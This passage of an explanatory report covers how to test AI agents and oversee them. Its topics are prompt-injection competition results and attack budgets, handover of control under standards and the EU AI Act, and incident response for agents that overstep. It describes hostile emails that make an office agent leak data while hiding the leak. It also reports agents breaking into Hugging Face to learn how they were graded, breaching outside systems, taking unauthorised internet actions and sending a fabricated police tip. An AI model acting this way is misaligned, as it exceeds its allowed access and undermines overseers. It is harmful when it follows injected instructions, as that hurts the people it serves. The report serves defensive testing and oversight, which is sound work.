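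These rates depend heavily on what counts as an attempt and what counts as a success. Participants could try an attack privately as often as they liked before submitting it to the judges, and they made 67,634 submissions. The 8,648 successes are 3.2 per cent of all attempts but 12.8 per cent of submissions. The concealment check also makes a large difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, but only around half of those also passed the check on the reply. Attacks that fail this check can still do harm, since leaking a supplier list damages a company even if the agent discloses that it sent the list.

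Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers usually know less, but they may not care about concealment and may be able to send several messages, adjusting each one to the agent's response. The rates are therefore more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often attacks will succeed in practice, and Dziemian and colleagues warn against using them to measure security in deployment. The comparison is also limited because most models ran with their reasoning mode off and participants chose which ones to attack.

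### Why a pass rate needs an attack budget

A success rate of 0.5 per cent is the one in 200 of the earlier example, in which an attacker who kept sending hostile emails would probably get through. In general, if each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The term (1 − p)ᵏ is the probability that all k attempts fail. If p is 1 per cent, the probability that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so the attacker has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The next table applies the formula to four of the rates from the competition.

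| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% | 99.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| Kimi K2 | 4.8% | 39% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 59% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The difference between the most and least resistant models is a factor of 17 with one attempt, but it almost disappears with 1,000. It still matters to attackers who have to pay for each attempt or who risk discovery, since they need 139 attempts for an even chance of success against Claude Opus 4.5 and only eight against Gemini 2.5 Pro. A company that blocks a sender after five suspicious emails therefore benefits much more from a resistant model than a company that never notices such emails.

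Real attempts are not independent, so assuming that they are can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's chance of success. Suppose an agent is immune to attack in half of its tasks, and attacks succeed 2 per cent of the time in the other half. The average success rate is 1 per cent, but an attacker limited to one randomly chosen task succeeds within 100 attempts only 43 per cent of the time. An attacker who knows which tasks are vulnerable succeeds 87 per cent of the time. Attackers also learn from their failures. In the competition, the number of successes against each model grew roughly in line with the number of attempts, so there was no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

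A requirement that "99 per cent of attacks shall fail" is therefore as incomplete as "the system shall be robust". It needs an attack budget, which sets how many attempts and how much time, skill and knowledge testers may use. For the office agent, a usable version might give ten experienced testers 40 hours each and 5,000 attempts in total, and show them the agent's instructions but not its weights. The agent would meet the requirement if the testers obtained the supplier list in no more than one of 20 scenarios. These figures are illustrative. A standard on red teaming would be a natural place to define such budgets.

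Very low success rates soon become impossible to demonstrate. To keep an attacker's chance of success over 1,000 attempts below 1 per cent, p has to be below about 1 in 100,000. By the same calculation as for the truck, testers would need about 300,000 attempts without a success to support that claim with 95 per cent confidence. That is more attempts than the competition made against all 13 models, and the result would still apply only to attackers no better than the testers.

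### Why a fixed set of attacks goes stale

Collecting attacks once and running them against every new model would take far fewer resources, but the results can be misleading. The organisers tried this with 2,679 of the successful attacks. None of the attacks that had worked on the open model Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Claude Opus 4.5, so a laboratory that used only those attacks would have reported a success rate of zero for a model that participants had hijacked in 13 scenarios. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, however, succeeded between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on every other model.

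A fixed set of attacks also loses value as developers learn what is in it. The organisers gave AI companies the attacks on their own models to help improve those models. A developer that trains on those attacks will do better on them, but no one can tell from the score whether the model now resists the general method or only recognises familiar wording. Keeping the set secret delays this problem, but then outsiders cannot check the quality of the attacks.

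Repeating old attacks is still worthwhile as a minimum. If last year's hostile email works on a new version of the office agent, the supplier should know before release. Testers need to run each attack several times, because one that works once may fail the next time on the same model. If an attack succeeds half the time, a single run has a 50 per cent chance of detecting it, while five runs have a 97 per cent chance.

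The organisers keep the test relevant by repeating the competition with new scenarios and current models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the developer Reflection, lists further rounds up to August 2026. It also describes a three-week contest with large prizes that targets agents in the harnesses customers use. Changing the scenarios and models makes it hard to compare results over time. If the attack success rate falls from 2 to 1 per cent between rounds, the models may have improved, the scenarios may have been harder, or the best attackers may have stayed away.

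### What adaptive testing can establish

In adaptive testing, the testers know what defence they face and change their attacks in response to the results. This is much closer to what a determined attacker does than running through a fixed list of attacks. Dziemian and colleagues note that recent adaptive attacks easily get past defences with a previously reported attack success rate of zero. The earlier results may have been accurate for the attacks tested, but those tests didn't include an attacker who had studied the defence.

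*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) includes a contest in which people attacked ten models and five defences. Their attacks counted only if the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's, whereas the study's automated attacks counted if the agent completed the attacker's task, whether or not it completed the user's. The study's success rates for people and programs are therefore not directly comparable. A standard would need a single definition of success for all attackers.

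Adaptive testing gives much stronger evidence of weakness than of strength. One working attack proves that the agent is vulnerable, and the supplier can examine the attack. If the testers find nothing, the supplier learns only that those testers failed within their budget. The result can depend heavily on one tester. In the competition, the most versatile family of attacks, 63 nearly identical texts that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, came from a single participant. Without that person, the same agents would have appeared safer.

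An assessor could partly deal with this by hiring several independent teams and checking how far their findings overlap. If two teams each find ten weaknesses and nine are the same, testers of this kind would probably find few others, but if only one is the same, they would probably find many more. However, two teams with the same training may overlook the same things, just as the truck's camera and scanner both missed the worker on the platform.

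### What mathematical guarantees add

For small changes to an input, a proof can replace the search for attacks. Suppose the truck's network gives an image a score of 0.9 for "person" and the truck stops at any score above 0.5. Engineers might prove that changing every pixel by up to one brightness level moves the score by at most 0.02, and that this limit grows in proportion to the size of the change. If so, no change of fewer than 20 levels can bring the score down to 0.5. Within that range, the result holds for every attacker and doesn't depend on the attack budget.

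The proof applies only to changes within the range. An attacker who blocks part of the camera or hangs a poster in the aisle changes some pixels by far more than 20 levels. The guarantee also has the limits of the robustness proofs described earlier, which cover only chosen images and are hard to scale to large networks.

Prompt injection is harder still, because text has no useful equivalent of a small change. Adding "not" to an instruction reverses its meaning, while a complete rewrite may preserve it. In any case, an attacker can write an entire hostile email instead of slightly altering a harmless one.

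Controls outside the model can provide stronger guarantees. Dziemian and colleagues call for designs that restrict what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from determining its actions. If a conventional program blocks the agent from sending the supplier list to any address outside the company, no wording in an email can override the block, and engineers can check the program line by line. However, the agent can then no longer send the list to the company's outside accountant, even when the manager asks. If the program lets her approve exceptions, the guarantee depends on whether she reads each request before approving it.

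## Handing control from a machine to a person

If the manager has to approve each unusual email, she is nominally in charge of the office agent, but she can refuse an email only if the agent shows it to her before sending it, waits for her answer and obeys. The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), sets out such conditions in general terms. The 34-page document costs 159 Swiss francs. A free preview contains the definitions and the clauses on system states, but little more than headings for the cost of a handover, uncertainty and testing.

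TS 8200 defines controllability as the property that lets a controller intervene in an AI system's functioning. A controller is an authorised person or "another external agent", so the circuit that stops the warehouse truck could count as one. Controllers act through control points, such as a switch or a software function. The control points available for a particular purpose make up the span of control. The manager might be able to pause the agent and change its permissions, while her assistant can only pause it.

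### States and transitions

Under TS 8200, a system is controllable if it can show its state to the controller and carry out instructions that change that state. A state is a stage of operation, such as "reading the supplier list" or "deleting entries". Designers should choose states that make sense for the task, that qualified people can observe and that defined operations can bring about. Each state should also last long enough for someone to test it or act on it. If an agent can delete 400 entries in two seconds, its designers can give the manager time to act by adding a state called "waiting for approval".

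A safe state is one "that does not have or lead to unwanted consequences or loss of control". Every other state is unsafe, including any whose safety is uncertain. A system that cannot receive or carry out instructions is in an "out of control state", so a delivery robot with a jammed radio is out of control even if it is driving normally.

A system can fail and still be safe in this sense. In ISO/IEC's example, a system wrongly predicts that a borrower won't repay and blocks the loan. It has failed to operate as specified, but hasn't necessarily entered an unsafe state. However, the definition doesn't specify whose unwanted consequences count, so the borrower might consider the state unsafe.

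A transition between states can start with an instruction, a condition inside the system or an outside event. It may include a period of adaptation, as when a car speeds up and its stability control adjusts. If the transition fails, the system can return to its original state and try again, which takes time. Some side effects are permanent. For example, a stop command cannot recall an email that has already been sent. Stopping halfway can also do damage, for instance if an agent has removed an entry from one list but not yet added it to another. TS 8200 defines an "atomic operation" as one that a system is guaranteed either to perform or not to perform. Moving the entry in a single atomic operation would solve this problem.

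ISO/IEC accepts that some states of a deep learning system may never be identified, because nobody can determine all of a model's possible outputs in advance. A tester can check that the office agent pauses from every state on the designers' list, but cannot check that the list is complete.

### The transfer itself

In a control transfer, one controller replaces another. The old controller releases a set of control points (disengagement) and the new one takes them over (engagement). Neither has to use them during the transfer, so a driver can have control of a car before turning the wheel. If the car disengages before the driver engages, nobody is driving. TS 8200 notes that engagement can include a confirmation, and a cautious design would have the car keep control until it receives one.

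Control takes time, space, energy and materials, and it affects the surroundings. According to ISO/IEC, a transfer should ideally stay within reasonable limits of time, space, energy and complexity and cause little interruption to either side. Both sides may also lack information. When a car hands control to its driver, for example, it may be unable to detect whether the driver is awake, and the driver may not know why the car requested help.

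TS 8200 has separate clauses on verification and validation. In engineering, verification usually means checking a system against its written requirements, and validation means checking that it meets its users' needs. Verification includes functional and non-functional tests. For a car, a functional test might check that control passes to the driver on request, and a non-functional test might measure how long this takes when the car's computer is busy. TS 8200 also has a heading for retrospective validation, and its annexes give examples of how to document the results. A framework that covers both loan software and cars can hardly set a single time limit for handing over control, so someone has to work out the limit for each product.

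### A handover as a time budget

Suppose a car is driving itself at 30 metres a second (108 km/h) when a stationary lorry comes into view 150 metres ahead. At that speed, the car will reach the lorry in 5 seconds, but handing control to the driver might take 7 seconds (all figures are illustrative).

| Stage | What happens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The car recognises the lorry as a hazard | 0.5 |
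| Alert | It sounds a tone and shows a message | 0.5 |
| Understanding | The driver looks up and works out what is wrong | 2.5 |
| Takeover | The driver grips the wheel and the car releases control | 1.5 |
| Stabilisation | The driver steers and brakes steadily enough to avoid the lorry | 2.0 |
| Total | | 7.0 |

The lorry would be hit just as the driver took control, so the car has to reach a safe state by itself. Its braking distance is v²/2a, where v is the speed and a the deceleration. If it brakes at 6 m/s², it needs 75 metres and must start within 2.5 seconds of the lorry coming into view. Detection and the alert take one second, leaving the driver 1.5 seconds to respond before the car has to act. On a wet road, where the car brakes at 4 m/s², the driver has a quarter of a second to respond.

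To give the driver the full 7 seconds and still be able to stop if nobody responds, the car would have to see 285 metres ahead: 210 metres for the handover and 75 for braking. Alternatively, it could alert the driver and start braking at 3.4 m/s² as soon as it detects the lorry. After 7 seconds it would be moving at about 8 metres a second, 12 metres from the lorry, and it would stop just in time even if the driver were asleep. The handover would then be only a convenience, because safety would depend on the brakes and on the cars behind.

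IEEE 7009, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers on the fail-safe design of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, deals with this fallback. It concerns mechanisms that limit the harm when something fails, while TS 8200 covers how a controller can observe a system and take it over. The car needs both, because a sleeping driver cannot take over and a driver who is awake may want to steer around the lorry instead of stopping.

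### How quickly drivers take over

Real-world takeover times vary too much for one figure to suit every car. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, cites 1,143 takeovers in vehicles from four manufacturers, with manufacturer averages ranging from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. It also reports that drivers generally respond faster in urgent situations and that side tasks, especially mentally demanding ones, tend to slow them down.

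In the example, the driver takes 4 seconds from the end of the alert to takeover, which is longer than any of those averages. But a time budget must also cover slow drivers. If 50 per cent of drivers take 2 seconds, 45 per cent take 4 and 5 per cent take 8, the average is 3.2 seconds, but one driver in 20 would miss a 5-second limit. A standard should therefore set a limit that a stated share of drivers must meet, such as 99 per cent.

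Researchers usually measure these times in simulators. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes an experiment at Delft University of Technology in which participants worked on a memory task while a simulated car drove itself at 100 km/h. When the car was 7 seconds, or about 194 metres, from a collision, it beeped three times and displayed "Please Take Over!" Each participant went through nine takeovers and rated how much more or less time they would have liked, on a scale from −10 to +10 seconds. The ratings matter because a driver can avoid a crash and still have too little time to do so comfortably.

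*Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) compared giving participants 4, 8 and 12 seconds to take control. They watched a countdown while doing visual side tasks, and took over by pressing a red button on the steering wheel. The researchers tracked their eye movements and brain activity to assess how aware they were of the situation. These measurements are useful because a driver who presses the button has engaged but may not yet understand what is on the road.

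Both designs probably make takeovers easier than in ordinary use. The Delft participants knew a request was coming and received it 30 to 60 seconds after the car began driving itself, whereas a commuter may go months without one.

The samples are also small for setting a safety limit. The comparison of time budgets had 37 participants after exclusions. Even if all 37 had taken over in time, the result would show with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about 8 per cent of similar drivers fail. To show that fewer than 1 per cent fail, 299 drivers would all have to take over in time. Repeated trials with the same person are no substitute, because someone who reacts quickly once will probably do so again.

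### What European law requires of an overseer

The systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk include software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers. Most don't involve driving, and the person in charge may have hours to decide. Article 14 of the Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Oversight measures must match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The supplier can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended other parts of the Act but left the wording of Article 14 unchanged.

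The article lists five things that an overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts checking compliance with a checklist and testing it with real overseers. The table applies both methods to a recruiter who oversees software that ranks job applicants. Some of the checklist items come from the paper, and the others are illustrative.

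| What the recruiter must be able to do | What an inspector could tick off | What a test could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it | She has attended a training course | The share of planted faults she notices |
| Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output | Someone has told her about it | How much more often she makes mistakes when the software misleads her |
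| Interpret the output correctly | The manual explains the scores | The share of scores she explains correctly |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | The screen has an override button | The shares of wrong and right outputs she overrides |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | There is a stop button | The time from a fault to the safe state |

Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every output. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) distinguishes a person "in the loop", who must act before a decision takes effect, from one "on the loop", who can step in without taking part in every decision. It describes the Article 14 overseer as "on the loop", and argues that an overseer who really monitors a system may protect people better than someone who approves each decision as a formality.

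The article is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera to a database. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. But both may trust the match because they see the same high score on the screen, in which case the second review adds little.

### What the draft European standard is meant to add

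The draft standard prEN 18229-3 is meant to turn Article 14 into requirements that a supplier can follow. BSI describes it as intended mainly for organisations in any sector that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. The German standards body DIN published the draft in August 2026 and accepted comments until 7 October. Earlier plans had put logging, transparency and human oversight in a single document, and a guideline from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), still reflected those plans in December 2025. The guideline gives Spanish companies practical advice until the harmonised standards are ready. ISO/IEC 42105, a separate international document, will offer guidance on human oversight. Portail Qualité still listed it as under development in July 2026.

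The table of contents in DIN's draft *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) has headings under risk management for the "reaction timeframe", for cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, and for overload and conflict. These correspond to the self-driving car's time budget. The draft also distinguishes retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. A recruiter might review rankings at the end of the day, while a remote operator of delivery robots would respond to alerts.

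Another part of the draft covers functions for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and for moving to a safe state. It also treats awareness of automation bias and testing for it under separate headings. The separation matters because a notice on the wall can make the recruiter aware of the bias without changing her decisions.

### Why a stop button can pass inspection

An inspector can quickly confirm that recruitment software has a stop button and that pressing it halts the ranking of candidates. But the button is only useful if the recruiter notices that something is wrong, trusts her own judgement over the software's ranking, and has the authority to stop it. If her employer expects 200 decisions a day and questions every delay, she may never press it.

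*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) separates manual override from supervision in its list of checks. One check confirms that an operator can take control at any time, and another assesses whether operators are able to supervise the system and intervene when necessary. The software could pass the first check and fail the second, because supervision also depends on the people who use the system.

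Langer and colleagues warn that oversight that doesn't work may still pass a checklist, and that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company could always claim afterwards that its approach was the best possible. They suggest combining checklists with tests, for instance by adding a test when a checklist gives an unclear result. That would not catch the recruiter's problem, because the checklist clearly shows that the button exists and works. A better rule would require a test whenever the supplier's safety case depends on a person catching the system's mistakes.

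### What a test with real operators has to measure

Langer and colleagues describe a test in which overseers monitor a system for a set time while researchers record whether they detect faulty outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. The last point is easy to neglect. Suppose software sorts 1,000 applications and gets 20 wrong. A recruiter who accepts every decision is right 98 per cent of the time, even though she corrects no mistakes. Another recruiter catches 15 of the 20 mistakes but also overturns 49 of the 980 correct decisions, which leaves 54 wrong decisions instead of 20. If all mistakes are equally serious, she improves the result only if she overturns fewer than 15 correct decisions, or about 1.5 per cent of them.

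To measure automation bias, testers also need to know how people decide without the software. They could give the same applications to two similar groups of recruiters and show only one group the software's recommendations. When the software is wrong, the group without recommendations might make mistakes 20 per cent of the time and the group with them 45 per cent. The difference of 25 percentage points would be the effect of the wrong recommendations.

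The hardest condition to reproduce in a test is how rarely mistakes occur. If the software makes one mistake in 1,000 outputs and a recruiter checks 200 a day, she will encounter a mistake about once a week. To show with 95 per cent confidence that she catches at least 95 per cent of them, testers need her to catch 59 mistakes without missing any, which would take 295 working days. They could plant one mistake in every 20 outputs and finish in six days, but she would be far more alert when encountering ten mistakes a day than one a week, so the quick test tends to overstate how well she does in her normal work. Testers could instead plant occasional mistakes in her ordinary work over several months and correct them before they affect an applicant, though the software may well have changed by the time they finish.

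A tester must also know which outputs are wrong. This is easy when the software has misread a date of birth, but it is much harder to judge whether a ranking is fair, because fairness has several definitions and no system can satisfy them all at once. Tests of this kind are also expensive and need people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction. Langer and colleagues add that results from one setting may not apply to another, and that it is unclear whether a new version of the software or a new overseer requires a new test.

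### Whether better conditions can restore oversight

Defenders of human oversight can reply that poor results come from poor working conditions, which companies can change. Langer and colleagues group the possible changes into technical design, the selection and training of overseers, and the working environment.

The systematic review found that demanding side tasks tend to lengthen drivers' takeover times, which is fairly direct evidence for limiting their workload. For remote operators, a lighter workload also means that fewer requests have to wait. Suppose an operator receives ten requests for help an hour from delivery robots, at random times, and each takes two minutes. The operator is busy a third of the time, so a third of the requests have to wait. With three requests an hour, only a tenth do. But a limit based on average demand will fail when heavy snow makes every robot ask for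 help at once.

Good design can reduce the workload as well. If a conventional program lets the office agent write to known suppliers without approval, the manager might have to check 15 emails a day instead of 300. She would then have time to read them, although she wouldn't see emails sent to a known supplier whose mailbox an attacker had broken into. Companies can also compare screens or explanations in controlled experiments, as Langer and colleagues propose. Such an experiment would need about 150 overseers in each group, each facing one mistake, to detect an increase from 60 to 75 per cent in the share of mistakes that people catch. A large supplier could afford that, but a small one probably couldn't.

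The case for training is weaker. A course can teach the recruiter what automation bias is, but only a test can show whether she resists it when she is busy. Langer and colleagues still list methods for preventing this bias, and for preparing people to spot faulty outputs, among the problems that standards need to address using current research. Training also can't help when there is too little time to react. A driver who practises every week might take over in 3 seconds instead of 7, but on the wet road the car has to start braking a quarter of a second after the alert.

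## Keeping AI agents within their instructions

The manager of the office agent would have thousands of decisions to make, compared with one for the driver in a handover. If the agent takes an action through its tools every two seconds, it takes 1,800 an hour (all figures for this agent are illustrative). A person who needs 20 seconds to judge each action can check only 180 an hour, so reviewing everything would take ten people per agent. If the company instead checks one action in a hundred at random, a single unauthorised action has a 99 per cent chance of escaping review.

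Even a reviewer with enough time could miss a violation, because each step may look ordinary. Reading old messages, logging in and opening folders are all routine, and only the whole sequence shows that the agent used someone else's password to open the payroll folder.

Permissions don't keep an agent within its instructions, because they are usually broader than the task. Eurasia Review's opinion piece *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* gives the example of a purchasing agent that is allowed to compare offers but not to place an order. If both actions go through the same supplier account, the account's permissions might not separate them. The limit then exists only in the instructions, which the agent has to interpret.

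### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how an evaluation was grading them, according to AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during security evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, also in July, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet across 10 of 122 runs.

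Of these figures, only the British one can be given as a rate. Violations occurred in 8 per cent of runs, with a 95 per cent interval from about 5 to 14 per cent. This isn't a failure rate for products because, as Eurasia Review points out, the institute deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some of the providers' safeguards to see the agents' full capabilities. It found no resulting harm. The two counts also show that a standard would have to specify whether it counts runs or individual actions. A limit on the share of runs with a violation would treat a run with one unauthorised action the same as a run with ten.

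Agents can also exceed their instructions outside tests. According to Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, on 9 October Anthropic described further unintended actions by its Claude models, several of them during regular use, and said the actions had minimal real-world impact.

According to AI as Normal Technology, AI safety researchers largely attribute the Hugging Face breach to a failure of alignment, the effort to make models pursue what their developers intend, while security specialists largely blame companies for neglecting basic precautions. On the first view, a standard mainly needs tests of how agents behave, and on the second, it mainly needs requirements for networks and permissions, which engineers already know how to inspect.

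### The October practices

The ten practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published on 16 October are closer to the second view, since most of them concern the systems around the model. The next table gives examples of what the agencies ask for, based on their document and the summaries in National Law Review and The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The last column lists evidence an assessor could use.

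| Stage | What the agencies ask for | Evidence an assessor could use |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare (practices 1 and 2) | Access only to what the task needs; clear limits in the instructions; a way to stop agents quickly; drills; approval of the risk by senior leaders | A comparison of the permissions an agent has with those it uses; results of attempts to reach blocked addresses; drill records |
| Detect (3 and 4) | Monitoring of the model, harness, host computer and network; protection of the monitors from the agents; tests of the monitors | The share of planted violations that the monitors report, and how long each report takes |
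| Respond (5 and 6) | Tamper-resistant logs; automatic shutdown; a pause for similar agents; new credentials in place of exposed ones | An outsider's reconstruction of a drill from the logs alone; the number of actions after the alarm |
| Recover (7) | Clean copies of the model and software; a check of every safeguard before restart; a record of the remaining risk | A replay of the incident against the new safeguards |
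| Report (8 to 10) | Notice to affected parties and the government; publication where appropriate | The dates of the event, its detection and each notice |

### Preparing for incidents and detecting them

The requirements for preparation are the most detailed. The agencies want operators to discard infrastructure after one use where possible, to limit communication between agents, and to let agents reach only approved network addresses, through a monitored gateway. They also tell operators to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses "frequently". This assumption is useful for testers because they then can't claim that nobody could have expected an agent to notice a stray password.

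Access must be limited to what is "necessary", but the agencies don't say how to determine that. Suppose the office agent has 40 permissions and uses 12 of them in a month. The other 28 may be unnecessary, or some may be needed for a yearly task. A standard could require unused permissions to lapse after 90 days unless someone renews them. An assessor could check compliance from the account records.

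Approval by senior leaders is harder to assess. Before training, testing or deployment, an organisation should carry out a structured risk assessment and proceed only if its leaders are satisfied with the risk. An assessor can confirm that the leaders signed the decision, but leaders at two companies could approve very different risks. According to National Law Review, one assessment can cover several runs. A standard would therefore have to specify how similar those runs must be, since an assessment for an agent that reads email may not suit one that can also send it.

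The agencies ask operators to define each agent's boundaries before trying to detect violations, because a monitor can't recognise a breach of a limit that nobody has written down. A standard would then need a minimum detection rate and a maximum rate of false alarms. Suppose an organisation's agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which ten are violations. A monitor that catches 95 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of ordinary actions will raise about 1,000 false alarms a day. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred will be real, so staff would probably stop reading them. If a monitor with the same detection rate wrongly flags only one ordinary action in 10,000, about half its alarms will be real.

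A canary is a decoy that no task requires an agent to open, such as an imitation payroll file. Canaries avoid most false alarms because an agent that opens one has almost certainly exceeded its instructions. But they do not detect agents that overstep elsewhere.

The Mitiga executive who criticised the exclusion of prompt injection also argues in TechRadar that the monitoring practice omits the accounts and keys through which a deployed agent acts. His point is a good one, because mail servers and file stores keep their own records of what each account did, and the agent doesn't write those records. If the office agent's log shows 15 emails and the mail server's shows 16, the manager knows something is missing.

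### Stopping an agent and restarting it

The number of actions an agent can take before it stops is roughly

N = r(d + s)

where r is the number of actions it takes per second, d is the time until the monitor raises an alarm, and s is the time from the alarm until the agent stops. If the office agent takes one action every two seconds, the alarm comes after 30 seconds and the shutdown takes 10, it takes 20 actions. If 100 copies develop the same fault at once, they take 2,000.

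The agencies ask for mechanisms to stop agents "rapidly" but set no time limit. According to Eurasia Review, the British institute terminated its runs and isolated the machines within an hour of detecting unusual data transfers. That is fast for a human team, but an agent that acts every two seconds could take up to 1,800 more actions in an hour. Participants at NIST's May workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. A standard could therefore limit how many actions an agent can take after a violation, as well as how long it can keep running, with a lower limit for irreversible actions such as sending an email.

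The Vanguard USA reports that shutdown policies should also cover monitors that fail or are tampered with. This is the same principle as cutting a truck's power when its scanner fails. An assessor can test such a policy by switching off the monitor during a drill and checking whether the agents stop.

Shutting down one computer may not stop an AI agent, because the agent can use several tools and connected services. ExecutiveGov reports that workshop participants wanted more attention to revoking credentials and to containment based on what an agent has authority to do. Eurasia Review describes a hypothetical military logistics system whose operator suspends its authority to redirect shipments. The main screen confirms the suspension, but the system had delegated part of the work to a second agent, which keeps issuing changes through another service. The article proposes that defence organisations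 show, under stress, that they can revoke authority across all such delegated processes, confirm the revocation with independent records, and continue essential work without the AI.

That proposal is closer to a usable test than "rapidly" is. For the office agent, a tester could issue the stop command at a random moment, then check the mail server and file store for later actions by the agent or by agents it had started. The test might allow no more than five such actions in each of 59 trials. If the agent passed every trial, the company could be 95 per cent confident that the command works at least 95 per cent of the time under those conditions.

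After the shutdown, the agencies want organisations to preserve model weights, training checkpoints, environments and logs as far as the investigation requires, including records of actions that the system rejected. Without those records, investigators could miss that an agent tried ten locked folders before it found an open one. The agencies also want people to verify the key facts and models from a different family to cross-check them, presumably because a model from the same family might make the same mistakes.

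A standard could also set how long companies must keep logs. According to TechRadar, one of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and nobody noticed for 72 days. A company that deletes its logs after 60 days would have no record of such an event when it began to investigate. But keeping logs longer also means holding sensitive data longer, so a standard might require companies to keep the record of actions for a year and full transcripts for a shorter period.

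Before restarting an agent, operators should verify that the strengthened safeguards would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. A replay gives a clear result, because the safeguards either block the recorded actions or don't. But it tests only those actions. A live agent that is blocked may try something else, so testers should also run the agent on the same task many times. A standard would have to specify the number of runs and whether they must use the model version involved in the incident.

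Recovery from an incident during training must also avoid reinforcing the behaviour that led to the incident or making similar behaviour harder to detect later. If a developer trains a model to avoid whatever set off the monitor, the number of alarms could fall because the model oversteps less or because the monitor now catches less of the overstepping. An assessor who only counts alarms can't tell which has happened. A second monitor not used in the training would provide better evidence.

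### Reporting incidents and near-misses

The agencies ask organisations to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those that were not its final target, and to share timelines and transcripts with each affected party's incident responders. After meeting their legal reporting duties, organisations should voluntarily give NIST and the NSA information on incidents and near-misses. These reports should explain the unauthorised actions as well as list the affected systems.

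Compliance with a reporting deadline would be easy to check from dates. TechRadar reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, and that Google took about four months to confirm one by its Gemini model. A US Senate bill would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA. A standard would also have to specify when the reporting period begins. If it begins at detection, a company could take 72 days to notice a false police tip and still meet a 72-hour limit. If it begins at the event, even a careful company may miss the deadline. Separate limits for detection and notification would therefore make sense.

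The number of reported near-misses would make a poor acceptance criterion, because a company with better monitors will find more of them. The reports are more useful for learning what went wrong, if others can compare them. Eurasia Review proposes that each report record the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, how the incident was contained and its effects.

The practices' lack of numerical limits may matter even while they remain voluntary. National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company designed and deployed AI reasonably. Until a standard sets limits, a court using that benchmark would have to decide for itself whether an hour counts as "rapid".

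### Japan's two criteria

Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) approaches incidents from the position of a business that depends on AI and can't simply switch it off. It starts from the premise that "incidents are inevitable" and adds two criteria, observability and controllability, to NIST's guide for responding to cybersecurity incidents. Observability is how well people can monitor a system's internal state, data flow and basis for decisions in real time. Controllability is how well they can minimise the impact of its autonomous behaviour. This definition of controllability is narrower than the one in ISO/IEC TS 8200 because it mainly concerns containment and recovery after an incident.

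The two criteria give four combinations. The names in the table are the institute's, and the examples concern the office agent.

| | People can contain it | People cannot contain it |
|---|---|---|
| **People can observe it** | "Ideal": the manager sees which memo misled the agent and blocks that memo | "Limited control": she watches the agent delete entries but has no way to stop it |
| **People cannot observe it** | "Limited observation": she can stop the agent but doesn't know what went wrong, so she shuts everything down | "Unmanaged situation": she finds the entries gone and the agent still running |

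The institute wants organisations to contain a fault in the smallest possible unit. Instead of shutting down the whole agent, they might disconnect one outside service, switch to another model or stop the agent from writing to its memory. The US agencies ask for automatic shutdown of the affected runs and a pause for similar agents. The difference fits their audiences, because a pause in training mainly wastes time and computing power, while a pause at a factory can stop production.

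Containing an agent one part at a time depends on diagnosing the fault correctly. If the manager blocks a memo but the fault is in the agent's memory, the agent will keep making mistakes. For an agent that can do serious harm, it would be safer to stop everything first and restore each part once someone has cleared it. The institute's approach suits agents whose mistakes are easy to reverse, or that would be dangerous to shut down suddenly.

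Japan's definition of an incident is also broader. It covers unexpected behaviour that departs from ethical norms or safety standards and exceeds the risk tolerance of society or an organisation, whatever the cause. In one of the institute's scenarios, a planning agent reads a report containing hidden instructions and ships an unauthorised order overnight. The model's developer insists the model is working normally, the company that supplied the agent sees only an unexpected command, and the customer never learns the cause. The US definition of a control incident excludes hijacked agents like this one.

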